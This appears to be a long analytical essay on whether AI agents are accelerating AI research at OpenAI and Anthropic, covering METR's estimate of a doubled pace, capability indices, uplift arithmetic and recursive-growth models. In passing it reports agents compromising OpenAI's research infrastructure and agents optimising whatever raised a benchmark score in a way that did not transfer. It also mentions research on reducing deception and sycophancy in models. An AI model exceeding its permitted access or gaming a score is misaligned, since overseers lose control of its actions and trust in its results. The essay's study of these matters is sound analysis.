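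Reproducing published research is another task with a clear right answer. In CORE-Bench, a model is given the code and data behind a paper and has to rerun the code and confirm the results. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024, and fifteen months later they scored close to the maximum.

### More code, but how many more experiments?

If agents are this useful for building and running, researchers should be producing more code and running more experiments. Code output has clearly increased. *Grendel1209's Shortform* (Grendel1209, 2026), a LessWrong post on the charts in OpenAI's November report, says a naive reading of the chart of code per contributor would suggest an eightfold gain in productivity. But the post also notes that the number of experiments per researcher has almost levelled off, while use of agents has risen by about 900% since July.

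This can be true even though OpenAI reported a record for August in experiments per active experimenter. A number that rises slowly can set a record every month and still look flat beside one that doubles every month. The count may also have stopped rising after August. In either case, experiments have grown far more slowly than the effort going into them.

The most likely reason is a shortage of compute, and some events at OpenAI support this. On 20 July the company temporarily shut down a service it used for training, because agents had compromised its research infrastructure. On 7 August it added restrictions on Astra, its most capable model at the time. Over the following week, the chips allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the loss. These figures imply that Astra-class models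 had been using about a quarter of the combined allocation. If researchers can use most of the freed compute within a week, they probably had experiments waiting.

Some explanations for a flat count are less worrying. Researchers may be running larger or more careful experiments. Agents may also have let more people run an occasional experiment, which would lower the average per experimenter even as the total grew. And much of the new code may be for tools and infrastructure that will be useful later.

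Even if compute is the constraint, agents can speed up research by wasting less of it. For example, if 10% of chip time goes to runs that have already failed without anyone noticing, perfect monitoring would increase useful compute by 11%. Agents could speed it up more by choosing better experiments, but there is less evidence that AI can do the phases of research this depends on.

### Designing experiments

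Anthropic published its first demonstration of Claude running an open-ended research project from start to finish in April 2026. The problem came from AI safety: can a weaker model reliably supervise a stronger one? Researchers study this partly because people may one day have to supervise systems more capable than they are. The score is the share of a gap that a method closes,

$$\frac{\text{result} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}},$$

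where the floor is how well the weak supervisor does alone and the ceiling is how well the strong model does when it trains on correct answers. With a floor of 60% and a ceiling of 80%, closing 23% of the gap would mean a result of 64.6%, and closing 97% would mean 79.4%.

Anthropic reports that two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week, while a group of Claude agents closed 97%. The agents proposed and tested hypotheses, designed every experiment themselves, and shared findings with one another. They ran for a combined 800 hours and used about $18,000 of compute, or $22.50 an hour. Two people working for a week put in perhaps 80 hours, so the agents had about ten times as long, and the comparison is less even than it looks from the scores alone. But a company can buy another 800 agent hours far more easily than it can hire ten more researchers.

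More importantly, the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. The agents searched for anything that raised the score in one setup, so some of what they found may work only there. A method that fails on large models is of little use to an AI company. People also chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and Anthropic describes setting the direction as their only meaningful role.

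*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han et al., 2026) reports a similar result across more problems. AI agents at Anthropic reduced ten measurable failures, such as deception and sycophancy, in small open models, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. People had already characterised these failures well, so the agents had a clear measure of improvement and could test as many methods as their budget allowed. This is strong evidence that agents can design useful experiments once people have found a way to measure a problem.

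### Choosing the next step

Researchers spend much of their day looking at the latest result and deciding what to try next. Anthropic tested how well Claude models make this decision, using Claude Code sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers investigated open-ended problems, such as a training run that kept crashing. It selected 129 moments at which the researcher took a detour before getting back on track. It gave various Claude models only the work up to that moment and had them propose a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better.

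Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, beat the human choice 51% of the time. Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. With 129 moments, a 13-point difference is only slightly more than chance could plausibly produce, so it is decent but not conclusive evidence of improvement.

The level of 64% means much less than the trend, because Anthropic deliberately picked moments at which the person had chosen badly. It ran the same test on 127 other moments at which the researcher's next move was already strong, and there the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Taking both results at face value, suppose that researchers go astray at a share w of all decisions. The model's step would then be better

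$$0.64w + 0.20(1-w)$$

of the time, which exceeds one half only if w is above 68%. Anthropic's researchers would have to be going wrong at more than two thirds of their decisions before it made sense to hand every decision to the model.

A researcher could do better by following the model only at the right moments, but the test doesn't show how to recognise them, because the judge, unlike the researcher during the session, knew which detours had failed. The judge also knew only the results of the path the researcher took, since nobody ran the experiments that the models suggested. A proposal that resembled the eventual solution would look good to the judge, while an unusual idea that might have worked even better could look like another detour.

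Deciding which results to trust is part of analysis too, and more output means more to check. For example, OpenAI released a large set of mathematical results from an internal model on 6 October 2026. The next day, according to The Rundown AI, it revised fourteen manuscripts and withdrew three others because a sign error undermined an argument and the work that depended on it. A careful reader or a proof checker can find such an error in a written proof, but checking a surprising result in AI research often requires running the experiment again, which uses scarce compute.

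The evidence on communication is mostly indirect. Posts in one of OpenAI's main internal channels for technical support have declined, and several teams that held office hours to help researchers with their experiments saw attendance fall. One team ended its sessions to work on other improvements. Agents evidently answer many of these questions faster. But colleagues also learn from each other by asking for help, and an Anthropic employee described each question that goes to Claude instead as "a lost bid for human collaboration". Interviewees at OpenAI complained about "AI slop", so at least some of what agents write wastes readers' time.

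### Does research taste still matter?

Anthropic considers research taste a human advantage "for now". This means skill in choosing which problems matter, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested part of this skill in *TASTE* by having models choose between two AI safety proposals in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for humans.

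Guessing on 92 pairs would usually give a score between 40% and 60%. The best model's score is at the edge of that range, while 77% is far outside it. *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (Wang, 2026) reports a November rerun of the test with three newer models, two of which scored near chance and one below it. Small differences on 92 pairs are mostly noise, so these results don't prove that models' taste has got worse, but they show no sign of the rapid improvement models have made on nearly everything else. The labels are also only experts' opinions of the proposals, so a model with unusual but excellent judgement would score badly. A few years of results from the proposed projects would be a better standard.

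Anthropic argues that paradigm-shifting ideas arrive years apart and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude does well. On this view, even if Claude never develops good research taste, people could spend nearly all their time setting directions for a much larger amount of work. This is a strong argument, but incremental research also involves constant choices, and agents are making those choices harder. Anthropic's staff already have far more new ideas than the company can pursue.

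The *TASTE* scores can be used to estimate what this costs. Suppose that one idea in ten is good, so p = 0.1, and that a judge who sees one good and one bad idea picks the good one with probability a. After choosing the better of two random ideas, the chance of having a good one is

$$p' = p^2 + 2p(1-p)a.$$

One round of judging raises the chance of picking a good idea from 10% to 15% with a = 0.77, and to 12% with a = 0.6. A better judge helps more when agents generate more ideas. If the judge narrows sixteen ideas to one in four rounds, the chance reaches 42% with a = 0.77 but only 19% with a = 0.6. A company would then need to run an average of 2.4 experiments per good idea with the better judge, 5.3 with the worse one, and 10 if it picked at random. The calculation treats each choice as independent and the experts' labels as correct.

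Judgement about which ideas to test matters most when experiments are expensive. On small models, agents can make up for bad judgement by trying all sixteen ideas and keeping the best, which may be how they beat the 28 researchers. The weak-to-strong project shows the limit of this approach. The idea that does best on small models may not work at full scale, and nobody can afford sixteen frontier training runs to test them all there.

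Interviews at OpenAI suggest that people's lead over AI in research ideas may already be shrinking. The Rundown AI reports that interviewees credited humans with a sample of ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said that Codex helped generate key pretraining insights for GPT-6.2 Astra. They still criticised the agents' research judgement. Both could be true if agents now produce some excellent ideas among many poor ones, and researchers pick out the good ones. One researcher had "no confidence" that their own edge in ideas would last.

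## Is a leading AI company progressing faster, and is AI the cause?

Anthropic has probably been improving its models faster since October 2025 than before. METR, which spent eleven weeks at the company, estimates that the pace has about doubled, but would not be surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3. It also guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. That guess is much harder to assess because Anthropic redacted most of METR's reasons for it. The gains in researchers' productivity that outsiders can estimate would explain an increase to only about 1.3 to 1.5 times the old pace.

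### Many tests, one score

A single benchmark is useful for only a few years, because at first nearly every model fails it and later nearly every model passes. A capabilities index gets round this by putting many benchmarks of different difficulty on one scale. The usual method, item response theory, comes from educational testing. It gives each model an ability θ, and each question a difficulty b and a discrimination a, which measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) uses it to build an index of mathematical ability, with this formula for the chance that a model answers a question correctly:

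$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

A program then searches for the abilities, difficulties and discriminations that best fit all the known results.

On a question with a = 1 and b = 0, a model with θ = 0 is right 50% of the time. That rises to 73% at θ = 1 and 98% at θ = 4. Increasing θ from 4 to 5 adds only about one percentage point, so the question no longer helps to tell strong models apart. Harder questions can extend the scale upwards without any model taking every test, as long as some models have answered both the old and the new questions.

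The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI set the scale of its own index, ECI, by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. "Twice as fast" therefore means gaining twice as many points a year, which is not the same as becoming twice as capable in a year.

Anthropic's internal version of the index, AECI, uses about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them Anthropic's own, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of the method. Anthropic adds Epoch AI's public data, but too few results connect the two sets to compare AECI and ECI scores directly. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, guesses that AECI contains more coding and agent tasks, while ECI depends more on mathematics at the top of the scale. If so, AECI is more relevant to a feedback loop, since AI research consists largely of coding and agent tasks. But outsiders can't inspect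 most of its benchmarks.

### From points to pace

To test whether the pace of progress has changed, Anthropic plots its models' scores against time and fits two straight lines that meet at a break date. The acceleration is the later slope divided by the earlier one. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a LessWrong post that redraws METR's chart of AECI, gives the recent trend as about 29 points a year. If that is 1.9 times the earlier slope, the earlier slope was about 15 points a year.

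With only a year of data after the break, a few lucky or unlucky scores can noticeably change the estimated slope. For example, Epoch AI scores Claude Opus 4.5 at 149.9 on the public index, with an interval from 146.6 to 152.6. That is about three points either way, or about ten weeks of progress at the old pace.

A sudden jump can also look like a steeper slope. Suppose a company gains 15 points a year throughout, plus six extra points at once, halfway through the year after the break. If the second line has to start where the first one ends, its best-fitting slope is about 22 points a year. The method then gives an acceleration of 1.45x, although the underlying pace never changed. Only results from later models can distinguish a jump from a faster pace, because after a pure jump they would keep rising at the old rate.

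Epoch AI deals with this by comparing eight curves, including one straight line, two separate lines and several curves that bend upwards. It fits each curve to the early data, checks how well the curve predicts the next six months, then adds one more result and repeats the test. A curve that only fits the noise in the early data predicts the later data badly. This method works best with several years of results, so it is not yet much use for assessing a change that began in October 2025.

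### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes METR's assessment in detail. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people at Anthropic. They held about fifteen interviews with staff and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly for data analysis.

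METR described its access as "unprecedented" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). This access included separate measures for pretraining and reinforcement learning, and forecasts for a future model. But METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). It therefore presumably had to rely on scores that Anthropic had measured.

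METR compared the period since October 2025 with the period from March 2024 to October 2025.

| Basis of the estimate | Recent pace relative to the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9x (95% confidence interval 1.5x to 2.8x) |
| AECI, other choices of method | 1.1x to 2.9x |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4x |
| METR's overall judgment | about 2x, with 1.3x or 3x no surprise |

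The main estimate is that Anthropic made about two years of progress, at the old pace, in one year. The confidence interval excludes a constant pace, but it accounts only for random error within one method of analysis. Under the least favourable choice of method, there was hardly any acceleration.

METR also bases its overall judgment partly on redacted evidence. It writes that much of this evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers are also very uncertain about what it shows overall. METR limits its conclusion to well-specified tasks, says the link to broader real-world ability is uncertain, and warns that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated.

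The estimated acceleration has risen during 2026. In April, Anthropic's system card (the document a company publishes about a new model) for Mythos Preview put the acceleration from AI "well short of" a sustained doubling. Mowshowitz reports that the system card for Opus 5.5, about six weeks before METR's assessment, gave an overall acceleration of at least 1.5x. Another system card gave about 1.7x, or 1.9x with recent internal models included. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected only 1.15x to 1.3x for the year. If a single jump in the spring had caused the whole effect, the estimate should have levelled off or begun to shrink by October, because later models would have followed at the old rate. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed Anthropic's early warning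 threshold for automated research.

### Faster, or catching up?

The 1.4x figure for all developers comes closer to measuring progress at the frontier. METR gives two possible explanations for the gap between 1.4x and 1.9x. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later rise, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

Todd suggested a third possibility in the spring, that Anthropic had been behind on ECI and was catching up. Epoch AI's public scores partly support this. In early October 2025, Anthropic's best model on the index was Claude Sonnet 4.5, at 146.4, while OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro was at 150.3. If Anthropic has since drawn level, about four points of its recent rise came from closing the gap. Without those points, the rise would be 25 points a year instead of 29, and the acceleration would be about 1.6x instead of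 1.9x. This estimate is rough because the two scores have overlapping intervals and AECI uses a different scale. Catching up is usually easier than leading because other companies have already shown what is possible, so this part of the rise would be weak evidence of faster research.

Different reference lines also explain why two assessments of Mythos Preview from the spring seem to conflict. Todd reports that the model was roughly on trend when outsiders converted its score to ECI, but that it showed about six months' progress in two months on Anthropic's own index, AECI. A commenter on Todd's piece noted that both claims rest on the same AECI scores. The first compares Mythos with every company's models, and the second compares it with Anthropic's earlier models.

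OpenAI has its own index, OpenAI ECI, which helps to test explanations that apply only to Anthropic. If its slope also rose in 2026, Anthropic's catching up and the size of one of its models could not fully explain the increases. That would not by itself show that AI was the cause, since both companies also expanded reinforcement learning. In September OpenAI wrote that its overall pace of progress would probably not keep up with its figures for code and experiments.

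### One jump or a steeper line?

Mythos Preview was an unusually large step. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* observes that Anthropic appeared to make at least half a year's normal progress in two months. The model cost about five times as much to use as earlier ones, which Todd takes as some evidence that it was about five times as large. A company can bring future progress forward by making one model much bigger, but it can't keep making each new model five times as large as the last.

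In METR's chart, the unreleased models after Mythos continue to rise faster than the old trend. This makes it hard to argue that Mythos was a one-time jump and that the rate of progress otherwise stayed the same, a view Mowshowitz thought was defensible based on public models alone.

There could still have been both a jump and a steeper slope. dprkay had Claude redraw METR's chart in several ways. Without Anthropic's mid-sized Sonnet models, the data fit a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one quite well. If the new slope starts ten weeks after the first Mythos model, to give researchers time to benefit from it, the figure rises to 1.69.

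Opus models alone have recently risen by 34.8 points a year, faster than the 27 to 29 points of the larger Mythos models. That can't last, because the smaller models would soon overtake the larger ones. dprkay's explanation is that Anthropic can now train Opus on the output of Mythos, a method called distillation that lets a smaller model catch up quickly. This gain depends on already having the larger model, so it doesn't show that Anthropic is getting faster at advancing the frontier.

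dprkay concludes that the pace is probably about 2x now but was closer to 1.5x for much of 2026. The number of data points is too small to establish this. Two of the internal models in the chart share dates with public models, and may be different versions of the same pretrained model, in which case they add little independent evidence. dprkay also admits that the whole pattern could be noise.

If Mythos's size caused the jump, 1.6x to 1.7x is the better estimate of how fast Anthropic now improves its models from one to the next. If better algorithms caused it, the jump is part of the acceleration and 1.9x is the better estimate. METR, which has seen the training compute figures, is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. This is evidence against size as the main cause, though dprkay points out that Mythos could have been on the usual trend for compute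 if Opus 4.7 and 4.8 were well below it.

### What else could have caused it?

METR guesses that a majority of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, is due to AI. If the causes multiply, AI would account for a factor of 2^0.8, or 1.74, and everything else for a factor of 1.15. METR calls the judgment substantially uncertain and thinks other factors probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025. The 80% applies to the pace in October 2026, so it may not hold for the previous twelve months.

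Bot Mutiny reports METR's finding that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the central parts of model training, although researchers saw "signs of life". If METR is right about the 80%, most of AI's contribution comes from helping people work faster.

AI is an unlikely explanation for Mythos, because the people who built it had the help of earlier models, such as Opus 4.6. Greenblatt estimates that even Mythos Preview made researchers only about 1.6 times as productive, which Todd calculates would make progress about 1.2 times as fast. Earlier models presumably helped less, which is not nearly enough to produce six months' progress in two. AI is a more plausible explanation for the models that came after Mythos, because the share of research and development that Claude led at Anthropic rose from under 1% to 26% between February and August 2026.

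Several other inputs also grew, but an input can explain an acceleration only if its growth sped up. If a company has always tripled its training compute each year, its earlier pace of progress already reflects that growth. METR rules out faster growth in training compute, but research also uses compute for experiments.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that this second kind of compute accounts for much of what METR attributes to AI. If AI makes researchers K times as productive, they can test K times as many ideas, so the company has a strong incentive to give them K times as much compute for experiments. Using Greenblatt's formula for progress in software, the combined effect is

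$$K^{0.55} \times K^{0.45} = K.$$

On a logarithmic scale, labour gets 55% of the credit and compute 45%. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the argument, applies these shares to METR's 80%, which gives 44% for AI and 36% for compute. The remaining 20% is unexplained.

The weak point is the assumption that Anthropic can get more compute at a constant cost, but it has to buy scarce chips or take them from training and from customers. According to Barlark, AI would account for the full 80% only if each doubling of experiment compute made further compute about 2.5 times as expensive. Tadepalli thinks a leading company is unlikely to leave its compute badly allocated for a year. One researcher METR interviewed reports that ideas and compute are now the only bottlenecks, which suggests that extra compute would have been valuable, but also that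 researchers had less of it than they wanted.

Part of this disagreement is about the meaning of "cause". If Anthropic bought more chips because AI had made its researchers more productive, the extra experiments would not have happened without AI, and both 80% and 44% could describe the same events. The difference still matters for a feedback loop, because Cunningham and colleagues define self-sustaining acceleration as acceleration that continues without growth in outside inputs such as purchased chips.

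Hiring is another possible cause. By dprkay's count, two of the eleven researchers quoted in METR's report mention it. One calls it the biggest factor, and the other calls it one of the two biggest. Another researcher prefers an explanation that does not involve AI, but Anthropic redacted it. As with compute, hiring explains an acceleration only if the number or quality of researchers has grown faster than before.

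Reinforcement learning has already sped up progress once. Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures (ECI, METR's time horizon and the mathematics index). The data fit best when reasoning models had their own trend line, with a one-off jump and a slope two to three times as steep as the line for other models. The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It allows models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and companies have not focused on this setting in training.

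METR's comparison period begins in March 2024, so it includes most of the gain from the first reasoning models. A further expansion of reinforcement learning could have increased the pace again, but only for a time. If a company raises reinforcement learning from 1% to 10% of its training compute, reinforcement learning grows tenfold with almost no effect on the total. Another tenfold increase would use all of the training compute. *METR Time Horizons* made this argument when time horizons were growing tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024, and expected slower growth to return in 2026 or 2027. dprkay thinks the share may already be too high to double again. Reinforcement learning therefore seems a better explanation for the faster progress of late 2025 than for any continuing acceleration in October 2026.

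A company can also raise its scores by training on tasks that resemble its tests. Forecasting AI Futures considers whether tuning to Anthropic's internal benchmarks might explain the size of the Mythos jump. Tuning that stays the same from model to model raises scores but leaves the ratio of the slopes roughly unchanged, so tuning could explain the acceleration only if it increased after October 2025. The lack of acceleration on WeirdML shows that gains on popular kinds of task don't always carry over to others. It is also consistent with companies making real progress on the skills they train most and little progress elsewhere. That progress would still speed up a feedback loop, because AI research uses many of those skills.

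### How much uplift does a doubling need?

If AI caused the acceleration by making researchers more productive, the two figures should agree. As long as experiment compute grows no faster than before, the compute term in Greenblatt's formula cancels out, and

$$\text{progress speed-up} = (\text{researcher uplift})^{0.55}.$$

Kwa calculates from this that a 2x speed-up requires an uplift of 3.52x. The uncorrected uplift estimate from Anthropic's code output, 2.83x, gives a speed-up of 1.77x.

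This treats all progress as the result of research. If a third of it comes from larger training runs, as Greenblatt assumes, research has to run 2.5 times as fast to double the overall rate of progress, so Greenblatt puts the required uplift at 5.3x. The same correction lowers the overall speed-up produced by a 2.83x uplift to 1.51x.

Cotra reaches about 10x through a longer calculation. Cotra estimates that to double overall progress, research has to improve compute efficiency about 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before, or 2 to 3 times as fast after allowing for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's share of it. In Cotra's model, labour and experiment compute are about equally important, so the exponent is 0.5 and the uplift has to be the square of that speed-up, or 4x to 9x.

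The last step accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Greenblatt's formula describes the pace at one moment and leaves this out. In Cotra's account, growth in staff and compute used to make up for the rising difficulty. When the pace of progress doubles, researchers use up the easier ideas twice as fast, but staff numbers still grow at about the old rate. The uplift from AI then has to keep rising to hold the pace at 2x.

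Suppose that, at the old pace of research, ideas get 1.6 times harder to find each year, and that normal growth in staff and compute exactly offsets this. If research runs 2.5 times as fast, ideas get 1.6^2.5, or about 3.24, times harder to find in a year. Normal growth still offsets a factor of 1.6, which leaves a factor of about 2. With an exponent of 0.5, the uplift has to grow about fourfold a year to offset the rest, so an uplift that starts at 6.25x has to reach 10x after four months.

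| Share of progress from research | Exponent on labour | Do ideas get harder to find? | Uplift needed for 2x |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.55 | No | 3.5x |
| Two thirds | 0.55 | No | 5.3x |
| Two thirds | 0.5 | No | 6.25x |
| Half | 0.5 | No | 9x |
| Two thirds | 0.5 | Yes, for four months | 10x |

Most of the difference between 3.5x and 10x comes from the share of progress due to research and from the rising difficulty of ideas. The difference between exponents of 0.5 and 0.55 adds little. But the exponent is the least certain assumption. If research supplies two thirds of progress, the uplift needed for 2x progress falls from 21x at an exponent of 0.3 to 3.7x at 0.7, the ends of the range Redwood Research considers plausible. As Greenblatt understands it, the model of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, requires about 8x. Anthropic's estimate of about 40x corresponds to an exponent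 of only 0.25.

Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of 12x, close to Cotra's 10x. If they mean that their present work would take 12 times as long without AI, the uplift in value is only about 4.8x. By Greenblatt's formula, that makes overall progress 1.9 times as fast, which matches METR's main estimate. The match isn't strong confirmation, because exponents from 0.3 to 0.7 would give anything from 1.4x to 2.3x, and because the staff's figure is very recent while METR's covers a whole year. If AI had doubled the pace of progress for that whole year, the example above would require an uplift of about 26x by now, more than twice what the staff report. So either AI's contribution came mostly in recent months, as dprkay's reading of the chart suggests, or the difficulty of finding new ideas grows more slowly than in the example.

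The estimates from code output imply a smaller speed-up. An uplift of 2x, which seems the most likely figure for the second quarter of 2026, gives only 1.3x overall. That is below the interval for METR's main estimate but close to the 1.4x for all developers. The growth in the share of work that Claude leads suggests that AI may have become much more useful between spring and October. Extra compute for experiments could also close much of the gap. If Anthropic increased compute in step with researchers' productivity, as Tadepalli assumes, the exponents add up to 1 and an uplift of about 2.1x would be enough to explain AI's part of a doubling.

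An uplift near 2x is therefore compatible with a doubled pace only if much of the acceleration came from giving researchers more chips. If Anthropic's experiment compute grew no faster than before, either its researchers now gain far more from AI than the code figures suggest, or AI caused less of the acceleration than METR thinks.

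## Will the speed-ups compound?

Nobody knows yet whether the speed-ups will compound. A rough calibration by nine economists suggests that, up to spring 2026, the feedback from better AI to faster research was at most about 60% as strong as needed for progress to keep accelerating on its own. The feedback may have strengthened since. Much now depends on how fast new improvements get harder to find and how well extra researchers, human or AI, can make up for a shortage of chips. The evidence on both comes largely from years when people did the research and the supply of chips kept growing.

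### The simplest growth model

Let S be software efficiency, the amount of useful AI work a company gets out of a fixed stock of chips, and let R be all the research effort that has gone into software so far. In the simplest model,

$$S = R^{\,r}.$$

The exponent r, called the returns to research, is the number of times software efficiency (S) doubles each time total research effort (R) doubles. Doubling R makes software four times as efficient if r = 2, but only 1.41 times as efficient if r = 0.5.

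Now suppose that AI does all the research. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so effort per month is proportional to S. To double S, total effort has to grow by a factor of a = 2^(1/r). Starting from R₀, the first doubling takes (a − 1)R₀ of new work, and the second takes a(a − 1)R₀, which is a times as much. But the workforce is twice as large by then, so each doubling takes

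$$\frac{2^{1/r}}{2} = 2^{1/r-1}$$

times as long as the one before. If r is above 1, the doublings get shorter. If r is below 1, they get longer. The table assumes that the first doubling takes 12 months.

| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Fifth doubling | First ten doublings together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 16 years | about 1,000 years |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 24 months | 25 years |
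| 1 | 1.00 | 12 months | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 7.6 months | 6.3 years |
| 2 | 0.71 | 3 months | 3.3 years |
| 4 | 0.59 | 1.5 months | 2.5 years |

At r = 1.2, the doublings take 12 months, 10.7, 9.5, 8.5 and so on, and the infinite series adds up to about 110 months. Taken literally, the model implies that software would become infinitely efficient in a little over nine years. That is impossible, so r has to fall at some point, but the model doesn't show when.

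It would be hard to tell early on which row of the table applied. After two years, software would be 4.4 times as efficient at r = 1.2 and 3.6 times as efficient at r = 0.8. After five years, it would be 113 times as efficient at r = 1.2 and 14 times as efficient at r = 0.8.

In the short run, the length of the first doubling matters as much as r, so a loop that is slowing down can be more disruptive for a while than one that is accelerating. *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, uses a first doubling of one month as an illustration. Even at r = 0.7, where progress slows down, the next doublings would take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, and software would improve about 30-fold in under a year. At r = 1.2, where progress accelerates, software with a first doubling of 12 months would only double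 in that year.

### Where estimates of r come from

If software efficiency and research effort both grow steadily, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. For example, if efficiency doubles every 9 months and research effort doubles every 12.6 months, r is 1.4.

Epoch AI estimated r for image recognition, the field Eth and Davidson consider most relevant. Efficiency, measured by the compute needed to train a system to a given accuracy, doubled about every nine months from 2012 to 2022. Epoch AI measured research effort by counting people who had published papers on both computer vision and deep learning. Its 90% interval for r runs from 0.8 to 2.4, so even in the best-studied field, r could be above or below 1.

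| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (data efficiency) | 1.6 |
| Boolean satisfiability solvers | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

The last row compares a median improvement of 28% a year on problems with large datasets to growth of about 7% a year in American programming jobs and computer science degrees. Eth and Davidson advise taking it with "an especially large grain of salt".

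None of these fields is the one we care about. The chess programs, satisfiability solvers and linear programming methods mostly don't use deep learning. The image recognition figure measures the compute needed to train a system, whereas the model above depends on the compute needed to run one. Counting authors also leaves out secret work inside companies and changes in the quality of researchers and the compute they had.

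Eth and Davidson then make two upward adjustments. Techniques applied after the main training run multiply the gains from better training, which might raise r by up to a factor of two. New capabilities that efficiency figures miss might double it again. Their best guess is that r is between about 1 and 4. Raising the estimate for both reasons seems reasonable, but the sizes of the adjustments are judgments, and together they could raise an estimate of 1 to 4, the top of the range.

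More recent figures for language models don't narrow the range for r much. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both tripled each year, which gives r = 1. But they also cite estimates of algorithmic progress from 1.5x a year, for pretraining at small scale, to 10x a year, for the whole process of building a model. If research effort still tripled each year, those estimates give r = 0.37 and r = 2.1.

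Whatever r is today, it will be zero at the physical limit of what a given stock of chips can do. Eth and Davidson argue that this limit is probably far off. By their rough estimate, a human brain performs about 10²⁴ calculations by productive adulthood, while the largest AI training runs in early 2025 used close to 10²⁶. Matching the efficiency of human learning would then be a 100-fold gain, or between six and seven doublings. There may be a lot left to find, but this comparison doesn't measure how hard it will be to find.

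### When experiments need more chips

According to figures cited by Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI used about 10% of its 2024 research and development compute for final training runs and most of the rest for experiments. All past estimates of r come from years in which compute grew quickly. If that growth caused much of the progress in those years, a million AI researchers sharing a fixed stock of chips would achieve far less than the simple model predicts.

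The size of the reduction depends on whether labour can replace compute. Under Greenblatt's formula, effort per month grows only as S^0.55 if compute stays the same, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 0.55) times as long as the last. Progress then accelerates only if r is above 1/0.55, or about 1.8. At r = 1.2, each doubling takes 1.22 times as long as the last, instead of 0.89 times.

In that formula more labour always helps. With an elasticity of substitution below 1 there is a ceiling. For instance, at an elasticity of 0.5, with labour and compute equally important and compute fixed, research effort is

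$$\frac{2}{1/L + 1},$$

where L is labour relative to its starting level. Ten times the labour gives 1.82 times the effort, a hundred times gives 1.98, and no amount gives more than 2. Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate the real elasticity from changes in the relative prices of labour and compute, but Cunningham and colleagues describe the findings as inconclusive.

Eth and Davidson reply that as software becomes more efficient, each experiment needs less compute, so a fixed stock of chips can run more of them every year. They add that researchers can test ideas on small models and extrapolate to larger ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. They also argue that abundant AI labour could catch bugs before a run starts, stop a run as soon as the answer is clear, and turn to methods that need little compute, such as prompting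 or fine-tuning.

The first reply carries the most weight, because it can restore the simple model. If experiments get cheaper exactly as fast as software improves, effective compute grows in step with S and so does total effort. But Eth and Davidson point out that the useful size of experiment may grow too. Once the best models are far larger, a test on a GPT-3-sized system may reveal little about them. They also accept that working around a shortage of chips would itself slow research down, and lower their guess for r with fixed hardware to between about 0.5 and 2. (That already includes the compute constraint, so multiplying it by 0.55 as well would count the constraint twice.)

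A different problem is that some algorithms pay off only at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case, in which capability is

$$C = \min(A, T)\cdot T,$$

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. With T = 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising it further to 1,000 adds nothing. Research would stall until the company had built more data centres. The real relationship is surely less rigid, but Cunningham and colleagues regard the evidence that past progress favoured large scales as conclusive.

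Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that Anthropic's recent, roughly doubled pace of progress counts against the most extreme view, on which extra labour barely helps unless the growth of compute speeds up as well. The doubled pace also conflicts with the example in which research speed has a ceiling of 2, because on Greenblatt's figures it requires research to go 2.5 times as fast. But if experiment compute grew faster than before, as Tadepalli suspects, the ceiling would have risen with it. Davidson finds it more plausible that compute would cap progress at several times today's pace, and a company that has only reached 2x can't test that.

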